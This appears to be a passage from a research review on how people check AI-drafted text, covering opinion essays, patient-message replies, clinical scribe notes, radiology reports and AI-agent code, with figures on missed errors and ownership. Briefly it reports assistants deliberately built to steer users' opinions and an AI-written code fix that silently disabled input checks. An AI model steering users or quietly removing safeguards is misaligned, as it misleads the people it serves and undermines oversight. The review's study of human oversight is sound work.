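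Reranking also leaves open whether writers notice when a paragraph overstates their view. It shows that writers value the clarity and confidence that come with extremity, but they can like a paragraph for its clarity and still miss the overstatement.

Abdulhai and colleagues found some evidence that writers knowingly accept a loss of creativity and personal voice in exchange for AI help. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini as they liked. People who had the model write much of the essay rated it as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. However, the people who relied on the model had chosen to do so, and may have cared less about their voice to begin with.

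*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* found contrary evidence when 81 participants edited AI drafts of texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows and apologies. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but software that compares writing styles still placed the results closer to AI text than to that person's unaided writing. Yet the participants thought the edited drafts represented their style as well as their unaided writing did. They seem not to have noticed how much of the model's style remained, unless the software was measuring features that people don't think of as style.

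In Röttger and colleagues' study, the writers who said the AI version reflected their opinion better don't seem to have knowingly accepted an exaggeration. Still, some writers probably miss the exaggeration, and others probably notice it and accept it. A more specific warning could separate the two groups by telling a writer, before she approves a paragraph, that readers would probably place her own text at 70 and the AI version at 80. If she then toned the AI version down, she had probably missed the exaggeration, and if she left it alone, she was willing to accept it. The prediction models built for reranking could supply such figures, but their typical errors of 6 to 9 points might make them too imprecise for a single paragraph.

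### Telling editors who wrote the draft

Knowing that a draft came from a model might make people edit it more thoroughly. Hazra, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2026). They had GPT-4o write a second abstract for each of 45 published computer science papers. Then 297 people with a background in the field each edited three abstracts, either all human-written or all AI-generated. The researchers told only half of each group the source. Editors earned a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, picked at random, as doing justice to the research.

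The researchers measured editing by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

| Abstract | Did editors know the source? | Average edit (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-generated | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-generated | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

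When editors did not know the source, they changed an estimated 63 fewer characters in AI abstracts than in human ones, though editors with doctorates changed the AI abstracts more. Among editors who knew the source, the gap was 37 characters and no longer statistically significant. It was smaller because, compared with editors who did not know the source, they changed 62 fewer characters in human abstracts and 35 fewer in AI ones. Hazra and colleagues suggest that people hold back when they know an expert wrote the text.

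Hazra and colleagues conclude that AI abstracts received more editing when people knew the source, but their averages show less editing. It is also doubtful that disclosure narrowed the gap. The gap shrank by 28 characters, which could easily be chance, since the published averages and spreads imply a standard error of about 40 characters. The safest reading is that telling people a model wrote the abstract did not make them edit it more.

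That doesn't show they checked it less well, because the researchers planted no errors and nobody knows how many there were to find. Character counts are also a poor measure of how much a change matters. The analyst in the earlier example could correct her sales figure from 14 to 4 by deleting one character, while rewriting her opening paragraph might take several hundred. People who did not know the source found the AI abstracts more readable than the human ones (73 against 68 out of 100), so the AI abstracts may have needed less editing. The abstracts that people knew were AI-generated received the least editing and had the highest acceptance rate, although the rise from 70.6 to 77.3 per cent may be due to chance (p = 0.08).

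The kind of editing may matter more than the amount. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) used the keystroke records of these sessions to sort 3,941 bursts of editing by type. Among people with at least a master's degree, those who knew that an abstract was AI-generated spent a smaller share of their edits on restructuring (by 16 percentage points) and a larger share on replacing words and phrases (by 19 points). Da Silva and colleagues attribute this to a stigma against AI text. Another possibility is that people expect a model to choose words badly but trust it to organise the material.

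If so, they were checking for the wrong problems. By the researchers' measures, the AI abstracts had better-constructed sentences than the human ones but connected ideas less well from one sentence to the next. That weakness remained after an average of about 300 editing actions per abstract.

### Errors that editors kept

A study of audio description, the narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what is happening on screen, gives more direct evidence about errors. Untrained volunteers write much of the audio description for online videos. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners each described one short video from scratch and edited AI drafts for four others. For two of the drafts, the model was only told to describe the scene. For the other two, it also received professional guidelines, the soundtrack and its own descriptions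 of earlier scenes.

Editors finished the better drafts in about 14 minutes, compared with 31 for the poorer ones and 38 for writing from scratch. They kept 93 per cent of the better drafts, by a measure that combines wording, timing and delivery. Much of what they kept was good, but some was wrong.

The better draft for an origami video included an instruction to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only one of 13 editors corrected it. The draft for a neuroscience lesson placed a circle around the centre of the neuron, but the presenter had drawn it around the centre of one section. Only two of 15 editors revised that description. Editors did correct the draft when it described a horizontal fold as diagonal. Do and colleagues suggest that people catch errors that are easy to see and check, and miss subtle ones.

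These are the model's own mistakes, so they are more realistic than planted misprints. But the researchers chose them as examples, so they can't be used to calculate an overall hit rate, and there is no false-alarm rate. The researchers also didn't measure whether editors felt that the descriptions were their own. The editors could see the video, so access to the source was evidently not enough to ensure they caught the errors. They may have needed to stop and measure the angle, which few people would do unless they already doubted the draft.

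A draft can also make people less likely to include what it leaves out. A cooking video displayed the instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, and both AI drafts omitted it. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included the instruction. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the poorer draft did. The groups are tiny, but the difference between 14 of 16 and one of six is unlikely to be due to chance. People with the poorer draft had many other things to fix, and may have had little attention left for what was missing.

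Do and colleagues also saw signs of anchoring, in which a starting point pulls later judgements towards it. One editor noticed that the draft for a clip from the film *Tangled* left out Rapunzel hiding, so they added a sentence about it. But the new sentence repeated the draft's fault of calling her "the woman" instead of using her name. One participant preferred to work without a draft because, they said, it could bias what a person observes.

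### Feeling in control of a suggested text

Many writing tools suggest text while a person is still composing. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects what people write, using an assistant based on GPT-3 that they had set up to argue either for or against social media. They interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece with it, replaying each session on screen so that people could say what they had been thinking. They also analysed records of 1,291 sessions, 462 of them without AI, from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had found that such an assistant changed both what people wrote and the views they reported in a survey afterwards.

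The interviewees felt in full control because they could reject a suggestion or change it later. One said, "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied that the assistant had influenced the piece at all, because they had turned down some of its suggestions. Yet one participant who had meant to write mainly about the benefits of social media ended up writing about fake news and harassment. Some people could recognise such shifts when they watched the replay, but while writing they had been judging one sentence at a time.

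They also checked less carefully as they went on. Two participants said they read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust the assistant, and then accepted suggestions without reading to the end. This is closer to automation bias than to an effect of ownership.

When people in Bhat and colleagues' study edited a suggestion, they usually kept its main idea. They shortened it, swapped "however" for "but", or added an example from their own lives. One said, "It's the same ideas, but just written differently." Such editing could well make people feel more strongly that a text is their own, since it adds their voice and experience. In Zindulka and colleagues' experiment, this kind of work also made people misremember AI ideas as their own. However, Bhat and colleagues did not measure ownership or memory.

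The session records show the same influence on a larger scale. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. On average, people with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it, but it also influenced what they wrote themselves. Someone who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had four times the odds of covering it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

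The last two figures probably overstate the effect. The assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already typed, so someone who started writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between the two assistants is more reliable, because people did not choose which one they got. Both assistants were designed to be one-sided, so an ordinary one would presumably steer people less.

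Most of the interviewees accepted a suggestion if they agreed with it, or at least did not disagree. One said of the critical assistant's suggestions that "they weren't wrong!" Judging suggestions this way can catch a false sentence but cannot reveal an argument the assistant never suggested. If the analyst's chatbot had listed three true reasons for growth in the northern region and left out the most important one, she could have agreed with every line and still approved a misleading page.

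## Physicians who sign AI-drafted messages and notes

Many physicians now use AI drafts to answer patients' online messages, and some use software that listens to a visit and writes the note. Hospitals rely on physicians to catch any mistakes before they approve the text. Researchers have counted these mistakes in several ways but do not seem to have asked physicians whether the drafts felt like their own.

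### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

The best-known experiment is a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

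- One misspelled the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to respond adequately, according to Epocrates. Only five flagged the reply about the child. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians let through about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one physician corrected all four.

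Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least one physician in five must have edited a faulty draft without correcting the error. Edits are therefore weak evidence that someone checked a draft.

Afterwards, 95 per cent of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90 per cent that they were trustworthy, 80 per cent that they reduced mental workload, 75 per cent that they were safe to use and 70 per cent that they were accurate. At least four of the 20 physicians therefore agreed that the drafts were trustworthy without agreeing that they were accurate.

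Biro and colleagues suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. That would be automation bias, which fits the set-up better than attachment to the text does, because the physicians received finished replies they had not asked for or shaped. People in other experiments felt little ownership of text they received this way. But neither Medical Economics nor PcMED Project mentions a measure of ownership.

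Neither account mentions a group that answered the messages without AI, so the simulation does not show how many of the errors the drafts caused. A physician writing alone would have been unlikely to make that spelling mistake, but might still have taken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The accounts also give no false-alarm rate, so the hit rate of about one in three does not show whether physicians had low sensitivity or a high criterion. Counting edits to the other 14 drafts would not supply the false-alarm rate, because physicians often reword sound drafts for tone or length.

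### Most drafts go unused

At work, a physician can ignore the draft and write her own reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used audit logs to follow 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York City health system from October 2023 to August 2024. The professionals used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. Use rose from 12 to 20 per cent after changes to the model's instructions.

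The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that nobody answered. The 19.4 per cent is therefore presumably the share of drafts used among messages that did get an answer. If it were a share of all drafts, staff would have used one for nearly every reply, and the researchers would probably not have called use low. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found similar use at Stanford, where the 162 clinicians used 20 per cent of drafts on average, according to Physician's Weekly.

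This changes what the simulation implies for patients. Suppose a physician answers 100 messages, and the drafts are faulty as often as Biro and colleagues' were, which makes 22 faulty drafts. If she works from every draft and misses two thirds of the errors, about 15 patients receive one. If she uses a fifth of the drafts, chosen at random, about three do. (Biro and colleagues chose how many drafts would be faulty, so neither figure is a forecast.)

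Physicians don't discard drafts at random, which should lower the number further. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an AI checker and found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians had used, compared with 0.69 in the rest. However, the checker also counted faults that are easy to see, such as a lack of empathy. The researchers had expected clinicians to reject drafts with obvious flaws but miss subtle errors of clinical reasoning. If they were right, the errors in the used drafts are the hardest to catch, and physicians may miss more than two thirds of them.

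Discarding a draft also doesn't undo the effect of having read it. A physician who has just read in a draft that a child probably has a stomach bug may write the same thing in her own words. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that 122 physicians at UC San Diego spent more time reading messages when they had access to drafts, and no less time replying. Their replies also became longer, which suggests that the drafts influenced what they wrote.

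The low rates of use were measured in systems deployed in 2023 and 2024. As drafts improve, physicians will probably use more of them, and their work will look more like the simulation.

### How much editing a draft would need

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) warns that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one, but the underlying paper gives only indirect evidence for this. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 144,000 of the 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians that Dartmouth describes, then tested models on three sets of 100 to 300 messages. No clinician edited the drafts as part of their work. Another model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it, and estimated the editing needed to turn one into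 the other.

The estimate uses this formula:

saving = 2 × matching content ÷ (content of the draft + content of the clinician's reply)

Suppose the draft has ten sentences, the clinician's reply has five, and two match. To turn the draft into the reply, the clinician would delete eight sentences and write three, a total of 11 changes. The formula compares this with the 15 changes needed to delete all ten sentences one by one and write five. The saving is therefore 4 ÷ 15, or 27 per cent, which is close to the 25 to 26 per cent that Seegmiller and colleagues report for their best models. But a clinician who ignored the draft would only have to write five sentences, so a "saving" of 27 per cent can mean more work, depending on how much effort it takes to read and delete a sentence.

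When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as another's draft, the saving was only 24 per cent. Much of the editing evidently reflects differences between clinicians rather than mistakes by the model, so a heavily edited draft was not necessarily bad.

The content of the drafts is more worrying than their length. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36 per cent of their replies, but small models without special instructions or training did so in only 2 per cent. The models offered a medical assessment in 89 per cent of their drafts, compared with 34 per cent of the clinicians' replies. Some of the clinicians were following a guide to good replies that covered such questions, which probably widened the gap. In an example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The draft suggested that the drug might require some changes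 in diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. Such a draft may contain no false statements, so a physician who checked only its statements could approve it.

### Notes written from a conversation

An AI scribe records a visit, transcribes it and drafts the note for the patient's record. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating physicians checked 356 of their own draft notes for several kinds of error.

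| What the physician found | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Something left out by accident | 18.0% |
| Something invented by the AI | 11.5% |
| Something said in the visit but wrongly included or attributed | 9.3% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if uncorrected | 5.3% |

One note included an instruction for a patient to start taking aspirin for ankle pain, though the physician had not suggested it. Others gave an incorrect dose or wrongly listed someone as having diabetes.

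Physicians found these errors themselves, so the table omits any that they overlooked. The survey also asked them about each kind of error in turn, which does not happen in ordinary review. Taylor and colleagues did not check which errors remained in the signed notes.

In the 960 notes with editing figures, physicians changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. Physicians found nothing wrong with 68 per cent of the notes they rated, so leaving a note untouched doesn't prove carelessness. One physician changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words and another 69.3 per cent, which is harder to explain. They may have had different standards, or the scribe may have suited some specialties better than others.

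In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) counted errors in AI-drafted notes that no physician had edited. They ran 142 consultations, some real recordings with actors as patients and some scripted, through three commercial scribes and had an AI model search the 565 resulting notes for errors. The same model and one from another developer then tried to refute each important finding. After this check, 31.3 per cent of the notes still had at least one important error. Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, reviewed samples of these errors without knowing the models' verdicts and upheld 32 of 33.

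Two of the products described a physical examination in notes of telephone consultations. A clinician who read such a note could tell this was wrong without a transcript.

The 31.3 per cent figure depends heavily on how strict the review is. Fox and colleagues had one model review the same possible errors under two different instructions, and it confirmed 9.3 per cent of them under the strict instruction and 79 per cent under the lenient one. Published error rates for different scribes are therefore hard to compare unless the same reviewers produced them.

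### Errors that leave nothing on the page

Fox and colleagues found that omissions made up 23 per cent of the errors in AI notes, but the share was 54 to 86 per cent in several audits they cite. O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues argue in *For the record* (2026), a review of AI scribes, that omissions are hard to catch because a reviewer has to recognise what is absent. A physician can check a sentence in the note against her memory, but to notice an omission she has to recall the missing fact without any prompt from the page.

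The clearest evidence for this comes from AI reviewers. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on pairs of notes that differed in a single fact. The judges scored each note against the transcript. When the faulty note contained an added or altered fact, they scored it below the sound one in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs, depending on their setup. When the faulty note left a fact out, they scored it lower in only 50 to 63 per cent of pairs, where chance is 50.

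Rewording the instructions did not help much. The judges improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but both versions of this method still missed most of the notes with omissions. One caught 24.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the sound notes, while the other caught 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. These rates imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.2 for both, so the second caught more mainly because it flagged notes more readily.

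It is less certain that people have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that Biro and colleagues' physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. That comparison is weak because it rests on only four faulty drafts. The physicians also had the patient's message in front of them, so the warning signs missing from the draft were still on the screen. After a visit, the equivalent information is in the physician's memory or a long transcript. Do and colleagues' study of audio description does suggest that editors can fail to restore what a draft leaves out.

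### Who corrected the dictated notes?

O'Kane and colleagues cite one reassuring figure, that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018). They examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations dictated in 2016, before AI scribes existed. Software turned each recording into text, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared all three versions with their own careful transcript of the recording.

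| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the software | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the physician | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The percentages are shares of notes, not of errors. The transcriptionist, who had not written the note, did most of the correcting. The number of notes with errors fell by 106 at the transcriptionist's stage and by 15 at the physician's.

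The physicians' review still reduced clinically significant errors by about half, from 41 to 21, but other errors by only 27 per cent. They may have read mainly for medical meaning, or noticed the trivial mistakes and not bothered to fix them. Some probably did not read closely. Transcriptionists mark words they cannot make out so that the physician can fill them in, and 16 signed notes still contained these marks.

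This does not show that an outsider checks better than an author. The transcriptionists went first and could fix the easy errors, such as "cereal" for "serial", so the physicians saw only the errors that remained. The transcriptionists also worked from the recording, and correcting text was their job. A fair comparison would give both groups the same uncorrected transcripts, the same recordings and the same amount of time.

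One error survived both reviews. A physician had prescribed oxycodone, a strong opioid, every four hours *as needed* for pain, but the signed note left out "as needed" and still made sense. Missing words were not especially likely to survive the physicians' review, though, since those errors fell by 24 per cent at that stage and added-word errors by 18 per cent. Readers can often notice a missing word because it breaks the sentence, but a fluent AI note that leaves out a symptom has no broken sentence to alert them.

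The fall to 7.8 per cent is therefore poor support for relying on a physician to correct an AI scribe's note. Usually no transcriptionist sees the note first, so the physician has to do both jobs.

### Radiology drafts

A radiologist editing a draft report has the scan on screen and would have to read it anyway, so she is better placed than most reviewers to find errors. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one qualified radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started from an AI draft for half of the scans and from a standard template describing a normal chest for the rest. The researchers had GPT-4 write the drafts from the original reports and insert one to three errors into half of the drafts.

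The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds with the AI drafts. An independent radiologist counted an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report when the report began as an AI draft and 0.38 when it did not. This study includes a comparison without AI, which the accounts of Biro and colleagues' simulation do not, and it found no sign that faulty drafts led to worse reports.

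But the averages amount to about eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29. By a rough calculation, the result is compatible with anything from drafts reducing errors by 70 per cent to drafts increasing them by 75 per cent. Four of the seven researchers work for a company that develops AI for radiology. The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether or not it was correct. The highlighting would have helped readers check findings that the draft had invented, but could not show them findings that the draft had left out.

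Larger studies have measured report quality without planting errors. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists who edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports scored slightly higher for agreement (4.27 against 4.09) than those who wrote their own. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) found that 97.4 per cent of sentences in AI drafts were error-free, compared with 97.7 per cent in radiologists' reports. Drafts this good should improve a weak reader's work even if the reader checks little, but their errors are so rare that a reader may stop expecting them.

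*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research in which incorrect prompts from detection software made image readers miss cancers they had identified correctly without it. Similarly, wrong ratings misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. A draft can therefore improve reports on average and still, when it is wrong, cause errors that the radiologist would not have made alone.

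Time savings are ambiguous for the same reason. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported that AI drafts cut the time they took to read a CT scan and write the report from about 26 minutes to 13. They may have saved that time by typing less or by looking at the scan less. The radiologists said they had missed nothing in their own reading, but nobody had planted errors to test this.

### Approval without a standard for checking

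Official guidance relies heavily on the physician's review. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) analysed 74 documents from governments, regulators and health systems, 13 of which deal directly with AI scribes. A recurring assumption is that an AI note is provisional until a clinician reviews and approves it. Atiku calls this a "drafting fiction", in the sense of a legal fiction rather than a deception. Approval makes the clinician answerable for the text, as a signature does in other professions.

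Organisations use this convention for different purposes. England's Royal Devon health service reassures patients that clinicians will "always review the notes". The Australasian Institute of Digital Health requires clinicians to confirm that a note is "true, accurate, and complete". Ontario's privacy commissioner wants software to flag unreviewed notes and block their disclosure until someone reviews them.

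Atiku found much less guidance on what a review should involve. It does not settle whether a clinician should compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the recording or the patient's account. Few of the documents about scribes state how long a careful review should take or how clinics should protect time for it. Yet some of the same documents warn of invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and the tendency to trust software too much. A testing report from south-west England found errors in the summaries of every product it covered, and accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A physician who has learned to look for the errors typical of one version may therefore be looking for the wrong ones after an update.

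Atiku did all the coding alone and removed nearly half of the initial classifications after rechecking them against the source documents. The analysis also covers only what organisations have written, so some clinics may set aside time for review without saying so in official guidance. It contains no evidence about how many errors clinicians catch or whether they feel the notes are theirs.

The lack of a standard matters most when a physician signs late. In Zhou and colleagues' study, half of the dictated notes went unsigned for about a day or more after the transcript came back, and one went unsigned for 146 days. Under Manitoba's guidance, clinics should set AI scribes to keep data for 30 days. A physician there who signed a note after that would have only her memory to check it against.

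## Developers who approve code written by AI agents

A person describes a coding task to an AI agent in ordinary language. The agent reads the existing program, edits as many files as it needs to, runs tests and submits the result as a pull request, a set of changes that waits for approval. A reviewer, who may be a colleague or the person who assigned the task, then looks at the diff, which shows the lines the change would add or remove, and either asks for revisions or merges the change into the program. At the leading AI companies, models now write most of the code. On the code-sharing site GitHub, OpenAI's agent Codex opened more than 400,000 pull requests within two months of its release, according to research cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026).

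Camargo describes a hypothetical case in which a model adds a division by zero to a university's enrolment program, the developer approves the diff without reading it closely, and a student cannot enrol. Camargo argues that approving the line did not make the developer its author, and that knowing who produced the line does not settle who should have caught the error. Whether the developer felt that the code was hers, and whether that affected how closely she read it, are separate questions.

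Code can be checked by running it, unlike a report or a message. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, most of them professional developers. To check AI code, 73 per cent ran it and looked at the output, and 66 per cent traced its logic. Running the enrolment program would expose the division by zero only if the test reached that line. One respondent described an AI-written fix that had silently turned off the checks on user input, which a quick demonstration can easily miss.

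### How far the code feels like theirs

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, undergraduates had 30 minutes to complete three short programs. The researchers analysed the results of 55 students, of whom 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use a web search with its AI features switched off.

| Result | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the code they called their own | 44.6% | 80.8% |
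| Psychological ownership (1–5) | 2.92 | 4.30 |
| Claimed sole authorship | 7% | 50% |
| Accurately recalled a line of their code just afterwards | 48% | 85% |
| Score for the programs | 89% | 69% |

All but two of the ChatGPT users would have credited it in some way, and 11 would have named it as co-author or main author. This is very different from the AI ghostwriter effect, but the question listed ways of crediting the tool, which may have led more people to credit it. People also credited the AI more often in the postcard experiment that gave them a list.

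The 44.6 per cent is an average across ChatGPT users who worked in two different ways. Fifteen pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted ChatGPT's solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* did not assign students to these approaches, so it cannot show how much each one lowered ownership.

The students weren't asked to find mistakes in the code, but the ChatGPT users' weaker recall could still matter for review, because someone who can't remember her code will struggle to answer a colleague's questions about it. However, the ChatGPT users also spent about a third less time on the programs (16 minutes versus 24), which may be why they remembered less.

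*Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), a 30-person study that Camargo cites, found that people's willingness to answer for systems in use held fairly steady even as they felt less ownership. If responsibility makes people check, agents could take over the writing without removing the motive to review it. But accepting accountability is easy before anything has gone wrong, and Camargo notes that these studies do not show how people behave after a failure.

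Feeling responsible for code is also of limited use to people who don't understand it. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied a university course in which 18 pairs of students had a week to build applications with AI agents. The target was 100,000 lines of code, far more than they could have written by hand. Of the 33 students who answered a survey, 17 (52 per cent) felt responsible for defects in the code, and 55 per cent said they could not modify it without the agent. Six students were in both groups.

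The students claimed a median of 50 per cent of the ideas but only 20 per cent of the code. One said, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer." That student's team reached the target with the help of about 57,000 generated lines that the application never used. The team also rewrote the project's history to make its specifications look older than they were.

Students may have overestimated how much of the code was their own. Each time they saved a change, they had to record whether an agent had produced it and whether a person had written or edited any of it. Among the 15 students whose records allowed a comparison, the share of the code they claimed as their own was unrelated to the share of changes in which they had recorded handwritten work. Eleven had never recorded any handwritten work, yet they claimed a median of 20 per cent of the code. They seem to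 have claimed too much, though some may have forgotten to record small edits. Others counted their ideas as part of the code. One student claimed 55 per cent because the structure and modelling "were created before going to the agent".

Pinto and colleagues also compared partners who had worked on the same application. In 10 of 14 pairs, the partner who had saved more changes felt more ownership (p = 0.046), but there was no clear evidence that this partner knew the code better (p = 0.37). Directing an agent may therefore make people feel that code is theirs without giving them the knowledge to find its faults. The ownership result is tentative because the researchers ran dozens of comparisons and it barely reached statistical significance.

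### Reading the code before accepting it

The students had read a median of 30 per cent of the agent's code before saving it to the project, and 15 of the 33 had read a fifth or less. Several blamed the deadline and the size target. In Latif and colleagues' survey of working developers, 25 per cent said they read every line thoroughly before running the code, 45 per cent read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30 per cent skimmed it or ran it immediately. Only about one in nine respondents with up to seven years' programming experience said they read every line, compared with at least half of those with more experience.

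All but one of the 116 respondents had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read the code more carefully reported accepting fewer such bugs (rank correlation −0.53) and losing less of their sense of ownership (−0.46). In Pinto and colleagues' course, ownership also rose with the share of code read (0.43).

These correlations fit the responsibility hypothesis. A developer who regards code as her own may feel responsible for it, read it carefully and so approve fewer bugs. But, as with the office workers who challenged a chatbot's output, checking the code could instead be what makes it feel like hers.

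The two explanations predict the same correlation between loss of ownership and accepted bugs. One is that ownership affects bugs only by changing how carefully people read. The other is that careful reading separately preserves ownership and prevents bugs. Assuming simple linear relationships, the correlation should be about 0.46 × 0.53, or 0.24, in both cases, so measuring it more precisely would not show which explanation is right. Researchers could find out by assigning some developers to read all of the code and checking whether they then felt more ownership.

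Latif and colleagues acknowledge that general conscientiousness could explain part of these correlations. Conscientious people may read carefully, feel attached to their work and make fewer mistakes of every kind. Experience could have a similar effect. The bug counts are also self-reported, and people can report only the bugs they know about. Someone who never looks at her code again may believe she has approved very few bugs.

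Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build an application with their usual tools, and midway through asked each one to explain, fix or change part of it. Three who had written the critical code themselves went straight to the right file, while three others could not find it. Two more had typed hardly any of the code but were just as quick, because their teams had given the agent standing instructions that made it follow a structure the developers already knew. People can evidently navigate code they did not write, so a team may gain more by making an agent's work predictable than by trying to make developers feel they own it.

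Some people accept code they neither trust nor feel attached to. One developer kept code he doubted because providers charge for each token (a small unit of text) that a model processes. "If I abandon this output, all the tokens will be wasted," he said, adding that he would fix any bugs later. Despite his doubts, the money he had spent raised his threshold for rejecting the code.

### What reviewers say and what they do

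Reviewers say they are stricter with code written by AI. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI.

| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Start with high or very high trust in the code | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Block approval if they cannot verify part of the change in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
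| Approve it anyway and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they have reasoned through the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Often stop reviewing because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

These reviewers describe objecting to AI code on weaker evidence than they would need for human code, which signal detection theory calls a lower criterion. They should therefore catch more faulty changes but also delay more sound ones. Reasoning through the critical cases, if they really do it, could also improve their sensitivity, or ability to tell faulty changes from sound ones. The survey recorded only what people said they did, and asking about human and AI code side by side may have encouraged them to describe a difference.

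Experiments provide weaker evidence that knowing whether a person or an AI wrote code changes what people approve. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, 385 developers accepted or rejected revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Tang and colleagues studied 28 students and found that those who knew a model had written the code put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better on some measures. The students had to repair the code, so they had more reason to look for faults than someone deciding whether to approve it.

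Records from GitHub don't show much extra caution either. Agarwal and colleagues collected pull requests from 2,860 public projects with both human and AI authors. By early 2026, the median AI pull request was merged within two to three hours, compared with about eight hours for a human one. Half of the AI pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38 per cent of the human ones. Reviewers may have had less to discuss if the AI changes were simpler, and some may have discussed them elsewhere.

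In the same records, the share of AI pull requests that people merged without any human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 12 per cent by February 2026, close to the 14 per cent for human pull requests. This trend is reassuring, but a record that somebody took part in a review does not show how much of the code they read.

### Why polished code may get a shallower review

Agarwal and colleagues looked for causes in what programmers write about code review. They drew a random sample of 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, had a language model label the relevant passages, and worked out a theory by hand. The theory has 26 factors and 67 proposed links between them.

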